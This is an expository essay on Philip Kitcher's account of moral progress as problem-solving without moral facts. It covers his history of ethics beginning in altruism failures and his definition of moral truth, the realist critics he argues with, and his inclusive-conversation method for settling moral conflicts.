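# Philip Kitcher on moral progress as problem-solving without moral facts

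## Kitcher's question and his account of how ethics began

Philip Kitcher, a British-born philosopher and professor emeritus at Columbia University, holds that societies make moral progress by solving problems of living together, and can do so even if there are no moral facts to discover. His main examples are the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. Kitcher finds it hard to regard any of these as "mere change", like a change in clothing fashions. But calling something an improvement seems to require a standard, and if there is no fact that slavery is wrong, it is not obvious where the standard would come from. Kitcher acknowledges in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) that without a standard, the abolition of slavery in the New World would be no more of an improvement than its earlier return there.

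Many philosophers get their standard for moral progress from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist can say that slavery was wrong all along and that the abolitionists found this out. Kitcher uses the name "Discovery View" for the idea that moral progress is finding out existing moral truths. He rejects this view, and Kellogg (2022), in the review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, thinks he is right to do so.

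Kitcher's case against moral realism is partly historical. The journal of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker and early campaigner against slavery, describes how his doubts began. His employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman, and he felt uneasy after doing so. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, a glowing screen connected the rays to his change of belief. Kitcher finds nothing in Woolman's journal that could play a similar role. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries did similar things without unease, and his own unease became conviction only after long discussion with other Quakers and argument with slavery's defenders. One man's journal is weak evidence about how moral insight works in general, but it is still fair to ask realists how Woolman detected the moral fact when his neighbours did not.

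Kitcher's alternative is pragmatic naturalism, the view that ethics is a human invention for solving problems of social life and that philosophers can explain it without appeal to the supernatural or to a realm of values. The pragmatism comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, whom Kitcher read late. He told Capps in *I Am An American Philosopher* that after he arrived at Columbia in 1999, he gave one of his books to an older colleague, Sidney Morgenbesser, who said Kitcher sounded just like Dewey and asked whether he had read any. Kitcher had not, because he thought Dewey too difficult. Kitcher took from Dewey the idea that morality grows out of ordinary conditions of human life. People want things, live together, and approve of and resent one another before anyone has a theory. Kitcher complains in *Naturalistic Ethics without Fallacies* that Dewey never worked this idea out in full,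 and he proposes to do so with a method borrowed from Darwin, explaining a present-day practice through the history that produced it.

He did so at length in *The Ethical Project* (2011). *Moral Progress* (2021), which publishes his 2019 Munich Lectures in Ethics, is a much shorter book about the three changes above and how people might bring about such changes more reliably. It uses the history told in the earlier book as background.

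### From limited altruism to the first rules

The history begins with ancestors who had no ethics. Kitcher infers from the sites they left behind that they lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do, in small bands mixed by age and sex. The band size he gives varies a little between texts, but the difference doesn't matter much to his account. He puts it at 30 to 150 members in *Naturalistic Ethics without Fallacies*, 30 to 70 in *Experiments of Living* (an essay for The Humanist), and about 30 in a short piece that he also called *The Ethical Project*.

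Kitcher argues that animals cannot live this way without psychological altruism, which is adjusting one's own wishes, emotions and intentions to those one perceives in another, without expecting anything in return. Evolutionary biologists use "altruism" differently, for behaviour that raises another organism's reproductive success and lowers the agent's own, whatever the agent wants or feels.

Kitcher also has to explain how natural selection could have favoured such a trait. He suggests that it began as care for offspring, spread to other kin and finally reached unrelated animals. He explains the last step with what he calls the Coalition Game. He asks how primates came to share a place, whereas game theorists often start with players who already meet repeatedly and ask when they will cooperate. His answer is that weak animals that bonded with one another survived better in a harsh habitat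 than weak animals on their own. Because the game is too complicated for even a very clever animal to solve, he sees no reason to think that a scheming animal would have done better than one that simply cared about its allies.

This altruism was real but patchy. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) distinguishes three dimensions along which it varies. Suppose Ada comes back to camp with a bag of nuts and Ben is hungry. The intensity of her altruism is the weight she gives to his wish to eat, so she might hand him a few nuts or half the bag. Its range is the set of individuals she responds to in this way, perhaps Ben and her sister but not the man who joined the band last month. Its scope is the set of situations in which she responds, so she may share after a good day's foraging but not in a drought.

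When Ada turns her back on Ben in the drought, Kitcher calls it an altruism failure, a case in which someone does not respond to another's wishes or feelings. Primatologists often see chimpanzees that look like firm friends desert each other when food runs short, and making peace afterward takes time. Chimpanzees usually groom each other for at least three hours a day, and up to six when the group is tense, far longer than hygiene requires. Kitcher thinks that our ancestors also had to spend a lot of time making peace, which kept their bands small and ruled out many kinds of cooperation.

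They escaped through normative guidance, the capacity to check one's conduct by explicit rules or models of behaviour. In its crudest form, someone who had noticed that an action led to trouble told themselves, "Don't do that!" The first motive was fear. Ada now shares in the drought because she remembers the last fight, and Kitcher allows that she may feel nothing for Ben. Once people had language, they could also discuss rules together. Kitcher draws here on living hunter-gatherers such as the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, among whom all the adults of a band join such discussions on equal terms. He thinks the earliest rules required people to share and forbade them to start fights, because failures to share and outbreaks of fighting kept disrupting band life.

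The bands then had to get people to follow the rules. Wallimann-Helmer, in *Self-Conceptions and Evolution*, describes the sequence given in the book's manuscript: people first obeyed because others would punish them physically, later because they believed that gods or other unseen powers would, and eventually because they had learned to control themselves. Kitcher relies on a theorem by the evolutionary theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, which he summarises as showing that punishment allows cooperation "or anything else" to evolve in sizable groups. Punishment could therefore have sustained very different rules as well as the ones Kitcher describes.

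Punishers cannot watch everyone, but many societies have believed in an unseen being who observes all conduct and punishes offences that no human saw. Kitcher argues that the rules came before the gods, since early legal codes passed between societies with very different religions. Belief in such a being raised compliance, but it also gave people who claimed to know its will the authority to close a discussion that had once been open to the whole band.

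In Kitcher's account, trade grows out of sharing. A rule that everyone must share implies that it is desirable for every member to have enough, so the band looks for ways to produce more, and its members divide the labour and store food for hard times. Neighbouring bands also have things worth having, but nobody can trade with people who may attack them, so both sides extend some protection to outsiders, at first only during the exchange. Bands that manage this prosper, and their rules spread. Specialised work also gives people reason to value qualities such as industry and courage, first in those who hold demanding roles and later in everybody. This is roughly how Kitcher explains the origin of ideas of virtue.

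Kitcher's dates are rough, and he calls them speculative. He thinks ethics began at least fifty thousand years ago, with the arrival of full language. In a passage Smith quotes in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, he says he thinks rule-making was well advanced by thirty thousand years ago. Permanent settlements of hundreds of people appeared about ten thousand years ago, and by eight thousand years ago more than a thousand people lived together at Jericho and at Çatal Hüyük, in modern Turkey. Writing is about five thousand years old. Some of the earliest surviving texts amend much larger bodies of law, which is good evidence that people were making rules long before anyone wrote them down.

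### Where the evidence runs out

Kitcher presents only part of this account as established history. He separates "how actually" explanations, for which he has evidence that favours one account over its rivals, from "how possibly" explanations, which only describe a route compatible with what is known. The starting point, tense bands of limited altruists, and the endpoint, written codes, belong to the first kind. He maintains that the campfire discussions do too, because ethnographers have recorded similar ones. He acknowledges that the step from sharing to trade is of the second kind. Tools found far from the source of their raw materials show that Paleolithic people traded, but there is no evidence that they began trading in the way he describes.

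Even a possible natural route from ape-like bands to Mesopotamian law is enough to refute people who think that only divine revelation, or insight into a realm of values, could have taken humans there.

Kitcher's evidence for the campfire discussions is weaker than he makes it sound, since the !Kung are modern people and can only stand in for Paleolithic ones. Buchanan, a philosopher who also accuses Kitcher of conflating two accounts of what ethics is for, doubts that the first ethical societies treated women, or even all men, as equals. Kitcher replies that Buchanan's sources on women are controversial and cites other anthropologists, including Richard Lee on the !Kung and Christoph Boehm on hierarchy. His reply leaves the dispute among anthropologists largely unresolved. The dispute matters to Kitcher because he later recommends discussion on equal terms to people today, partly on the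 ground that ethics began that way.

### Did norms begin earlier, and for other reasons?

In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) think Kitcher starts far too late and with the wrong problem. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and their ancestors had been struggling on the African savanna for much longer. Those ancestors had children at short intervals, and the children stayed helpless for years, so there were always too many children to feed. They also began near the bottom of the food chain, scavenging what big cats had killed.

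Braddock and Rosenberg argue that getting out of this predicament required norms at nearly every step. Shared childcare freed mothers to forage and gave adults time to teach. Language needed a norm of truth-telling, which speakers are often tempted to break. It took over a million years to get from the simple hand axe to one with a handle, and they doubt that the design was the obstacle. Small bands died out and their good ideas were lost, and nobody could spend time inventing or teaching unless others fed them in return. A band without norms of exchange would therefore keep losing its inventions. They say all of this happened long before altruism failures became a serious problem.

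Kitcher accepts that ethics may be more than fifty thousand years old. He says that figure was a minimum and that an earlier origin would suit him better. He is right about the wording, since the footnote that Braddock and Rosenberg quote says "at least". He also grants that early humans coordinated in many ways before they had explicit rules. But he distinguishes "nice behavior", which chimpanzees also show, from the ability to reflect on behaviour and apply a rule to it, and he set out to explain only that ability. A band could have settled on a warning cry for lions without anyone formulating a rule about it.

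Kitcher rejects the objection that he has identified the wrong problem. He argues that altruism failure was part of every difficulty on Braddock and Rosenberg's list, because early humans could meet those difficulties only by working together, and their tendency to let one another down limited their ability to do so. This fits the toolmaking case well, since a band that copies a man's axe and lets him go hungry has failed to respond to his needs. But it also stretches the concept. Kitcher's stricter definition covered someone who usually responds to a companion but on this occasion does not. In the replies, altruism failure is "generic" and lies behind most breakdowns of coordination or commitment. This broader definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative, since fewer findings could count against it.

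The objection changes the timing and complicates Kitcher's account but does not overturn it. Kitcher admits that the complaint that his account is too simple is "probably correct". Elsewhere he goes further, saying that the main errors of the original version were its overemphasis on linguistic exchange and on altruism. The writers he draws on to correct it include Sarah Hrdy, whose work on shared childcare Braddock and Rosenberg had used against him.

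### Does the original function have to be the actual one?

A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more awkward difficulty about how Kitcher uses this history. Kitcher explains moral progress as ethics performing its functions better, starting with its original function of remedying altruism failures, and he explains moral truth in terms of progress. The reviewer argues that this requires the function ethics actually had at the start, not just one it might have had. If the first norms arose for some other reason, then remedying altruism failures is not their original function, and Kitcher can no longer criticise today's inequalities as a departure from it.

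Norms may instead have begun as ways of eating together without disgusting one's companions, or of keeping the group away from poisons and parasites. They may also have begun as by-products, without anyone solving a social problem, when people who were averse to doing certain things themselves came to condemn others for doing them.

In his 2012 replies, Kitcher does not mention the review, but he answers other critics who found his history too conjectural, and he concedes the central point. He writes that it would be "quite illegitimate" to rest claims about the nature of ethics on the first part of the book if it offered only a "how possibly" story. He argues that the parts he needs are better supported than that. Chimpanzees and bonobos show what goes wrong in bands of limited altruists, and hunter-gatherers have rules aimed at exactly those problems.

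This is good evidence that altruism failures plagued early bands and that rules against them are very old, but not that those rules came first. Kitcher traces many arbitrary taboos to later seers and priests, whereas on the parasite hypothesis some rules about food and contamination could be among the oldest. Nothing he cites from the Paleolithic decides between the two. The by-product theories are harder for him to answer. He can broaden his concept of altruism failure to include a rival problem, but on these theories there was no problem to include. The reviewer also points out that the book presents the link between altruism failures and normative guidance as a "how possibly" explanation, though this is the link Kitcher most needs to show was actual.

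The second objection is therefore only partly answered. Kitcher could claim only that remedying altruism failures has been a central function of ethics for a very long time, whether or not it came first, and the evidence supports this weaker claim. But he would then need a reason to give that function priority today that doesn't depend on its being the original one. The reviewer anticipates this reply and calls the resulting view "a simple pragmatism", in which people keep working on altruism failures because they value what it brings them.

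## How solving problems can count as progress without moral facts

The Discovery View explains moral progress in terms of truth. Kitcher instead defines progress first, without mentioning truth, and then defines moral truth as what lasts while people go on making progress. For the definition of truth, he borrows a phrase from the American philosopher William James, who wrote that truth "happens to an idea".

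His model for the first step is technology. A modern lock is better than a medieval one because it is harder to pick, and this comparison doesn't depend on any notion of truth. Kitcher's own example is transport. People wanted to reach distant places more easily, and cars, ships and aircraft let them do so. But the new vehicles created a need for better road surfaces, traffic signals, driver training, inspections and insurance. Engineers could deal with these problems without knowing what a perfect transport system would look like. Kitcher calls this progress "from" a problem rather than progress "to" a goal, and he thinks moral progress works the same way. A society that abolishes slavery has left something bad behind, whether or not there is a final moral code for it to approach.

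Old solutions can also stop working. In a lecture hosted by the American Academy in Berlin (2015), Kitcher traced social problems to changes in people's physical, social and cultural surroundings, which undermine institutions that once worked well. He applied this to democracy, global inequality and climate change.

### What makes something a problem

Kitcher holds that functions come from problems, and that the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failure. Nobody had to understand this for ethics to serve that function. A rule about sharing could help the members of a band even if they didn't know why they kept quarrelling.

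On a natural definition, people have a problem when they want something they cannot get. Progress would then just mean satisfying desires, and Kitcher would have to say which ones. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, notes that Kitcher found no way to pick them out without already assuming what progress is.

Kitcher argues that the problems behind ethics have an objective side. Living in a band whose members often let one another down frustrates its members' desires. It would also frustrate almost anyone else in their place, whatever they wanted, because the trouble comes from the situation rather than from anyone's particular tastes. Kitcher allows that a few unusual people might not mind.

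This test rules out eccentric wishes, but not the interests of a privileged group. Almost anyone who owned a plantation would have felt abolition as a loss. To count abolition as progress, Kitcher also needs to claim that ethics exists to solve one particular problem, people's failure to respond to one another.

Another critic, Chrysostomos Mantzavinos, complained that the notion of a function is "crypto-normative", meaning that Kitcher has hidden a value judgement in what looks like a description. Kitcher partly agrees, because he is saying that such conditions trouble normal human beings, and "normal" is arguably a normative word. But he points out that biologists say normal human beings have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and they find this out by observation, without any moral insight. His reply seems right about quarrels in a small band, but "normal" needs more care elsewhere, since many people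 long considered same-sex desire abnormal, and Kitcher counts their change of mind as progress.

Kitcher defines moral progress as fulfilling the functions of ethics more thoroughly and more efficiently. He says "functions" because, as with transport, solving the first problem produced others. As sharing led to specialised work, people began to want more from life than food and safety. Kitcher counts widening the range of lives people can lead as a later function of ethics. This function can conflict with the original one, and his method of discussion is meant to deal with such conflicts.

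### Truth as what people would keep

Every moral rule, such as "Do not lie!", has a matching statement, such as "Lying is wrong." Kitcher defines the statement as true if and only if people would adopt the rule in a progressive transition and keep it through an indefinite sequence of further progressive transitions.

The second condition matters most. Under an early form of the law of retaliation, if a man killed another man's child, the killer's own child had to die. Even if this was an improvement on an open feud, it fails the second condition, because people made further progress by punishing the killer instead. The statement that such punishment is right would therefore not be true.

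Kitcher's main example of a moral truth is that telling the truth is good and lying is bad. Nobody can observe whether people will keep this rule indefinitely, so he has to argue that they would always have reason to. He assumes that people will go on living together and exchanging information, and that they will need information from others to achieve what matters to them. If so, a liar will usually frustrate the wishes of the person who relies on the lie. Lying will remain a general type of altruism failure, and a society that dropped the rule against it would become worse at what ethics is for.

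Kitcher expects few statements to pass this test. The most likely to pass are vague generalisations that parents teach small children, such as that it is wrong to start a fight. These have exceptions, and people might make progress forever without settling every hard case. He also allows that some moral questions may have no single true answer. Suppose one society puts duties to parents above the freedom to choose one's own life, and another does the reverse. Both might go on improving forever without agreeing, in which case Kitcher would say that neither ranking is true.

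This works only if a true rule is one that people would keep on every path of continued progress. If one path were enough, both societies' rankings would be true, even though they contradict each other. The definition is therefore demanding, and Braddock and Rosenberg suspect that few rules can satisfy it. They compare moral rules to the polar bear's white coat, which helps the bear in the Arctic but makes it conspicuous as the ice retreats. Scientists can expect their theories to converge because the laws of nature presumably stay the same, but the conditions that moral rules have to suit keep changing, partly because people change them.

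Braddock and Rosenberg describe two such changes. In the first, an invention like cold fusion ends all scarcity, so altruism failures no longer do much harm and the rules against them become useless. Most people would say the rules were still right. In the second, scarcity becomes extreme. If two people have too little for both to survive, sharing equally may kill them both.

Kitcher replies that his assumptions about honesty describe basic conditions of human life. If people ever escaped those conditions, ethics would end, since "fully self-sufficient angels" would have no use for it. He claims only that people would keep the rule as long as ethics exists. He admits that one example does not settle the matter and that some familiar maxims may turn out not to be true.

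Abundance threatens Kitcher's account less than it seems to, because people with unlimited energy could still deceive, desert or humiliate one another, which he counts as altruism failures. Extreme scarcity is a harder case. If people in a starving world would make progress by giving up equal sharing, then by Kitcher's definition "resources should be shared equally" was never true, even in times of plenty. His reply defends honesty well, but the core of stable truths may contain little besides honesty.

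### What Woolman could have detected

Kitcher's historical case against realism rests on Woolman's unease about the contract he drew up. Braddock and Rosenberg set out the reasoning as follows. If realists are right, moral progress happens when someone learns a previously unknown moral truth. Knowledge requires a reliable way of forming beliefs. But the best explanations of how Woolman, or the women's rights advocate Mary Wollstonecraft, arrived at their views include no reliable contact with moral facts. People today have no better methods than those two did. So nobody has gained such knowledge, and by the realists' standard moral views have changed but not progressed.

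The contrast with Röntgen and his glowing screen is meant to support the third step. Kitcher considers two ways a philosopher might find something similar in Woolman's case. The first is that wrongness might be a tendency to cause feelings like Woolman's unease. But Woolman knew that his neighbours felt differently, and nothing about his unease showed that it was the correct response. The second is that an act might be wrong if it fails some test of reasoning, such as Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. There is no evidence that Woolman applied such a test, and it would not have settled the argument, because the defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were a legitimate exception.

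On Kitcher's account, Woolman saw that selling a person might be an altruism failure. He then had to persuade people who denied it, and the long argument that followed produced the progress. It was a poor conversation by Kitcher's standards, since it left out the slaves and both sides appealed to scripture.

Braddock and Rosenberg do not think realists need a story like Röntgen's. Philosophers can rarely show that their beliefs came from a reliable process, and this applies to Kitcher's beliefs about ethics as well. If being unable to show this is enough to discredit a belief, his argument discredits itself. Kitcher answers that practitioners of other subjects can often explain how they detect what they study, whereas moral deliberation seems to have no connection with the facts realists describe. This reply is convincing about physics, but much less so about philosophy.

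In the London Review of Books, Amia Srinivasan objects that Kitcher has the wrong realists in mind. Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon, Ronald Dworkin and Derek Parfit all deny that moral truths are objects somewhere in the universe. They think "keeping promises is good" can be true in roughly the way that "two plus two is four" is true. If so, Kitcher was wrong to look for something that acted on Woolman as X-rays acted on a screen. These philosophers still need to explain why Woolman got the answer right and his neighbours did not, but the explanation need not be causal.

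### A realism closer to Kitcher's own view

Rottschaefer accepts most of Kitcher's history but claims, against Kitcher, that it involves moral facts. For example, a hurt child gives a passer-by an opportunity to do something good. Rottschaefer calls such opportunities "affordances", a term for features of the surroundings that make an action possible, and he holds that some of them are moral properties. In his view, these properties exist before anyone responds to them, and people detect them through empathy.

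Rottschaefer's evidence comes from research on how parents discipline children. Suppose Sonia is hitting her baby brother. Her mother can punish her, withdraw affection, or point out how much she is hurting him. Psychologists have found that the last technique works best for getting children to adopt a moral rule as their own. Rottschaefer concludes that the harm itself, and not just the mother's disapproval, helps to teach the child. He then reads Woolman's unease as a signal from the same detector, now responding to people Woolman's society usually ignored. The signal was fallible, so Woolman still had to discuss it with others.

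Kitcher replies that Sonia grows up among people who already call some actions wrong. She would learn to use the word as they do whether or not it referred to any moral fact. A realist would have to show that people first acquired the idea of wrongness by detecting wrongness.

The research supports Kitcher here. It shows that noticing harm helps children learn, but Kitcher also believes in harm, and the findings don't require a further property of wrongness. His position on empathy is weaker. In *The Ethical Project* he says that Woolman was justified to the extent that empathy moved him, because people who draw attention to suppressed desires are likely to bring about progress. Braddock and Rosenberg think this gives the realist a possible reply. If moral truths rest on human interests, then empathy, which makes people notice those interests, could also be a reliable guide to truth. Woolman's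 case therefore does not refute a realism as modest as Rottschaefer's, but it gives no reason to prefer that realism either, since Kitcher and Rottschaefer explain the change by the same suffering, sympathy and long argument.

### Whether progress needs facts at all

Even if moral facts never caused anyone to change their mind, people might need them to call a change an improvement. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer separates these two claims. The laws of logic help to explain what good thinking is without causing people to think, and moral facts might play a similar role. Woolman's journal is not evidence against this second claim. Kitcher's comparison with technology answers it better, because people can judge a lock by how well it does its job.

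Sauer also examines the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that moral facts helped cause moral progress. Over the past three centuries, many societies have turned against slavery, torture and conquest. Huemer thinks this happened too fast for biological evolution to explain, and suggests that people gradually shed their biases and saw the moral truth more clearly. Sauer objects that people have been able to reason for far longer than three hundred years, so Huemer's suggestion does not explain why the change came when it did. He prefers the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation, which makes no use of moral facts. In Henrich's account, the medieval church's marriage rules broke up tight kin groups, and people became more used to trusting strangers.

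Other realists argue that cultures began with very different values and have slowly converged, as investigators of the same facts would. Sauer denies that they began so far apart. He cites research by Oliver Curry and colleagues on the ethnographic records of 60 societies. Where the records contained a moral judgement of forms of cooperation such as helping kin or dividing things fairly, the judgement was favourable in 99.9% of cases. This also gives some support to Kitcher's idea of a small shared core, although people might still abandon a nearly universal rule as they made progress.

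Sauer, however, does not think solving problems can define progress. He directs this criticism at the philosopher Amanda Roth, whose problem-solving account is broader than Kitcher's. Compulsory sterilisation of all minors would solve the problem of teenage pregnancy, but nobody would call it progress. When people stopped punishing a criminal's daughter for her father's crime, it is hard to say what problem they solved, other than that the old practice was wrong.

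Kitcher can answer both examples. Compulsory sterilisation overrides the wishes of the people it affects, so it creates altruism failures on a huge scale. The old law also ignored the daughter's wishes. But these answers depend on his claim that the function of ethics is to remedy altruism failures, not simply to keep the peace.

### The disease and its symptoms

Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher has not justified that claim. Imagine a ruler who ignores his subjects' wishes and stops the resulting quarrels by severely punishing anyone who makes trouble. Kitcher denies that this is moral progress, because the ruler has treated only the symptoms. Buchanan asks why that should matter if people first adopted moral rules to stop such quarrels.

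He thinks Kitcher moves between two descriptions of the original function. In the first, ethics exists to avoid the social costs of altruism failures, such as fights and wasted time. Anyone might want fewer fights, so this gives Kitcher the motive he needs at the start of his history, one that is not yet moral. But the ruler's method would serve that function. In the second, ethics exists to remedy the failures themselves, whatever they cost. The ruler's method then fails, but a commitment to acknowledging everyone's wishes for its own sake already looks like a moral one, so Kitcher would be assuming some of the morality he is trying to explain.

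In the early bands Kitcher describes, the difference had no practical effect. Every adult could threaten to stop cooperating, so the only way to avoid the harms was to respond to everyone. Once some people have much more power than others, there are easier ways to avoid them. Buchanan suggests two explanations Kitcher could have given for why ethics kept its wider function, but finds neither in the book. People might have learned to reason about their rules and come to value each person as such, or societies that took account of everyone might have outcompeted the rest.

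Kitcher answers by comparing social tension to the pain of a parasitic infection. The infection is people's limited responsiveness to one another, which causes trouble so often, and in so many areas of life, that people have to deal with it at the source. He also denies assuming any morality. An altruism failure is just a failure to respond to someone, which doesn't imply that everyone's wishes must count equally. The early bands had to consider all their members because they did in fact need them all.

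Kitcher has a good answer to the charge that he has assumed what he set out to explain. A historian can report that a king ignores his peasants without saying that the king is wrong to. Kitcher can also say that repression leaves the original problem unsolved, since the peasants' lives would still frustrate almost anyone in their place.

But the medical comparison works best when the person with the disease also decides on the treatment, as was roughly true in a small band. Under a king, the peasants suffer from his failures and he does not, and with enough soldiers he can do without any one peasant's goodwill. Kitcher's reason for treating the cause was that people needed one another, and that no longer applies to the king, who has the power to act. The original function therefore gives him no reason to provide the remedy that the peasants have every reason to demand. Buchanan says much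 the same about the richest people today, who have been very good at protecting themselves from the harms of inequality.

Some of the history Kitcher gives fits Buchanan's first description. He says that past progress came largely when the voices of excluded people became too loud to ignore. In a passage that Smith quotes, he writes that women gained more equality partly because "in the end, traditionalists wanted a quieter life". Smith takes the function of ethics to be remedying only the altruism failures that hinder cooperation. If so, then by Kitcher's definition of truth it would be false that women are simply the equals of men. They would be equals only to the extent that men had to treat them as equals to keep women's cooperation. Smith adds that if both sexes believed in full equality, women might press less hard for change, so the belief could help preserve inequality.

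Kitcher can reject Smith's narrower description of the function, but he then has to explain why the wider one should still guide people powerful enough to ignore it. This is hardest to explain when the others affected have no power to disrupt anything. Sauer discusses a later objection by Buchanan and Russell Powell, who point out that many people now give moral standing to infants, severely disabled people and animals, regardless of what they can contribute or threaten. Sauer replies that relatives who love a child or a disabled person will fight on their behalf. That may be true of many families, but farm animals have no relatives who can do this.

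## Settling moral conflicts through an inclusive conversation

Kitcher calls it a functional conflict when serving one function better means serving another worse, as when engineers have to choose between making a journey faster and making it safer. He thinks ethics contains a serious conflict of this kind. Its original function, remedying altruism failures, calls for attention to everyone, but its later function of widening the range of lives people can lead encourages the development of individual talent. Kitcher accepts that this brought inequality, because attention shifted from everyone's wishes to the success of the gifted. A society trying to solve its problems still has to decide whether equality or the development of talent comes first.

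Kitcher rejects two simple rules for judging moral changes that serve some functions of ethics but harm others. Counting a change as progress only if no function suffers would exclude most large reforms, while counting it as progress if any function benefits would exclude few. He thinks people have to weigh the gains against the losses, so his account of progress is incomplete without what he calls a normative stance, a view about what to value and how to go on from here. His own stance gives priority to the original function of ethics.

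Kitcher offers this stance only as a proposal. When the functions of ethics don't conflict, someone with the right knowledge can work out how to serve them better, so some ethical questions have experts. When they do conflict, the community has to decide together how much weight to give each. Philosophers can suggest ideas and draw distinctions, but they have no authority to decide for everyone else.

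### From "is" to "ought"

In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues argue that Kitcher's history cannot support his normative stance. They think he has no answer to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked how anyone could get from statements about what is the case to a conclusion about what ought to be. Even if people invented ethics to remedy altruism failures, it doesn't follow that people today should put that function first.

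Kitcher defends his stance partly on the grounds that it is coherent. O'Connor and colleagues reply that plenty of crude and harsh moral codes are coherent too. They think he also relies on continuity with the past. People have to start from the ethics they inherited, but that practical necessity doesn't make continuity valuable. O'Connor and colleagues would still call the abolition of slavery progress even if it had made people's moral views less coherent. In their view, people call it progress because it fits the values they care about most. They advise naturalists to defend those values with ordinary reasons, such as a policy's effects on people's lives, and to stop looking for further support in the origins of ethics.

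In *Afterthoughts* (2012), Kitcher replies that Hume's question wrongly assumes people start with only facts. He says they grow up with a mixture of factual beliefs and ethical commitments, which they revise as they learn more. He alludes to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. For Kitcher, the task is to explain how a group should revise the commitments it already has. He compares this with the two decades in which chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance they had thought burning things released. The chemists had good reasons, but nobody can set those reasons out as a formal proof. Kitcher hopes that people who learn about the early bands will come to see today's global tensions as the same kind of trouble on a larger scale.

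This is a good answer to Hume. Someone who already cares about other people's needs can learn from history which arrangements have met them. But O'Connor and colleagues are right that it doesn't show why the original function should come first, since the sailors also have commitments to talent and achievement on board. Kitcher comes close to agreeing when he says that he cannot fully justify his proposals until other people have considered and endorsed them. They then mostly disagree about whether that endorsement would carry any special authority. Kitcher thinks it would, if people reached it in the right way.

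### How the conversation runs

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher describes how to settle moral conflicts through an inclusive conversation, a method he calls democratic contractualism. Kellogg lists its eleven principles, and the philosopher Benedict Lane compares it to a well-run meeting. Suppose a town lets only men train as doctors.

The process starts when some women resent that the town's accepted morality permits this. Others must then second their complaint. It counts as urgent if well-informed representatives of every perspective in the town, starting from a presumption of sympathy with the women, would agree to include it among the matters for inquiry. The town cannot look into everything at once, and Kitcher counts its choice of complaints as justified unless these representatives would unanimously rank a neglected complaint above one that the town chose. This test is lenient,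 because a single dissenting representative is enough for a bad choice to count as justified.

If the complaint gets through, people make proposals and try them out. The matter is settled when everyone with a stake in the old arrangement or the new one would endorse the change. The male doctors therefore also have a say.

Kitcher sets three conditions on the conversation. It must include the perspectives of everyone the matter could affect, the participants must rely on the best available information, and they must regard one another with sympathy and as equals. No real discussion fully meets these conditions, so the test is what people would accept in a discussion that did. Kitcher still wants people to use the method. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Julia Hermann reports that he thought France's Citizens' Convention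 on Climate was a good start. He would like to see similar assemblies all over the world, which would then talk to one another and take account of future generations.

With this method, Kitcher redefines progress. In 2011 he measured it by how well ethics fulfils its functions. He now calls a change progressive "when justification sticks", meaning that people would keep the change through an indefinite series of justified resolutions.

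The 2021 definition better handles a case that Testini (2024) uses against Kitcher in *Progresso morale ed evoluzione*. In some herding societies without police, men protect themselves by answering every insult with violence. Giving up this code of honour would make them more responsive to one another, so it looks like progress on the 2011 definition, but it would also leave them open to attack. Testini thinks Kitcher never resolves this problem. The herders would presumably refuse to give up the code until something else protected them, so on the 2021 definition simply abandoning it would not be progress.

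Buchanan complained that Kitcher's 2011 version needed a fuller account of how people came to reflect on their norms and revise them. Kitcher conceded that he had not shown his discussants reasoning with one another. He said he should add conditions on when people must try to justify a proposal and on what a good justification looks like. The 2021 principles specify fairly well when justification is required, but they say little about what makes it good beyond requiring that supporting claims fit the best information. That requirement does not rule out bad arguments from accurate facts.

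### Who can take part, and as what?

Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. The tension is sharp in the case of slavery. Abolition affects slaveholders, so the conversation must include their perspective, but many of them had no sympathy for slaves. Kitcher can say that someone more sympathetic could represent the slaveholders' interests. That works in an imagined conversation, but a real assembly would have to either admit people who lack the required sympathy or leave out people whom its decision affects.

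Srinivasan, one of three philosophers who comment on Kitcher's lectures in the book, objects to the condition itself. According to Testini, Srinivasan argues that people who treat one another with deep mutual respect already accept a principle of moral equality. If so, Kitcher has put a moral idea into his supposedly neutral description of a good conversation. Kitcher answers that the method only continues morality's original work of making people more responsive to one another.

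This answer is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's earlier reply to Buchanan, in which he insisted that remedying altruism failures did not commit anyone to weighing everybody's wishes equally. He would do better to admit that equality is a moral commitment and treat it as part of the existing morality that people start from when they revise it. That would give him a moral premise without requiring a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, but he would have less to offer people who don't share the premise.

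### Complaints that nobody hears or nobody makes

Kitcher thinks two obstacles have held up moral progress. One is exclusion, where people complain and others ignore them. When a registrar in St. Louis refused to let Virginia Minor register to vote in 1872, she took her case to the Supreme Court. As Kellogg recounts, the nine justices who ruled against her were all men, so women who had a clear complaint, like Minor, had no place in the conversation that settled it.

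People often excuse excluding a group by calling its members unfit. If men argue that they need not engage with women's demands because women are unsuited to politics, Kitcher requires a separate inquiry into whether they are. The men cannot cite the restriction that the women are challenging as a reason not to listen to them.

The other obstacle is false consciousness, by which Kitcher means that people accept a moral practice that denies their group ways of life some of them could benefit from pursuing. In the extreme case, everyone accepts the practice. If it restricts women, for example, they don't protest, and even men who sincerely care about them conclude that nothing is wrong. A conversation that starts from complaints would never address such a practice.

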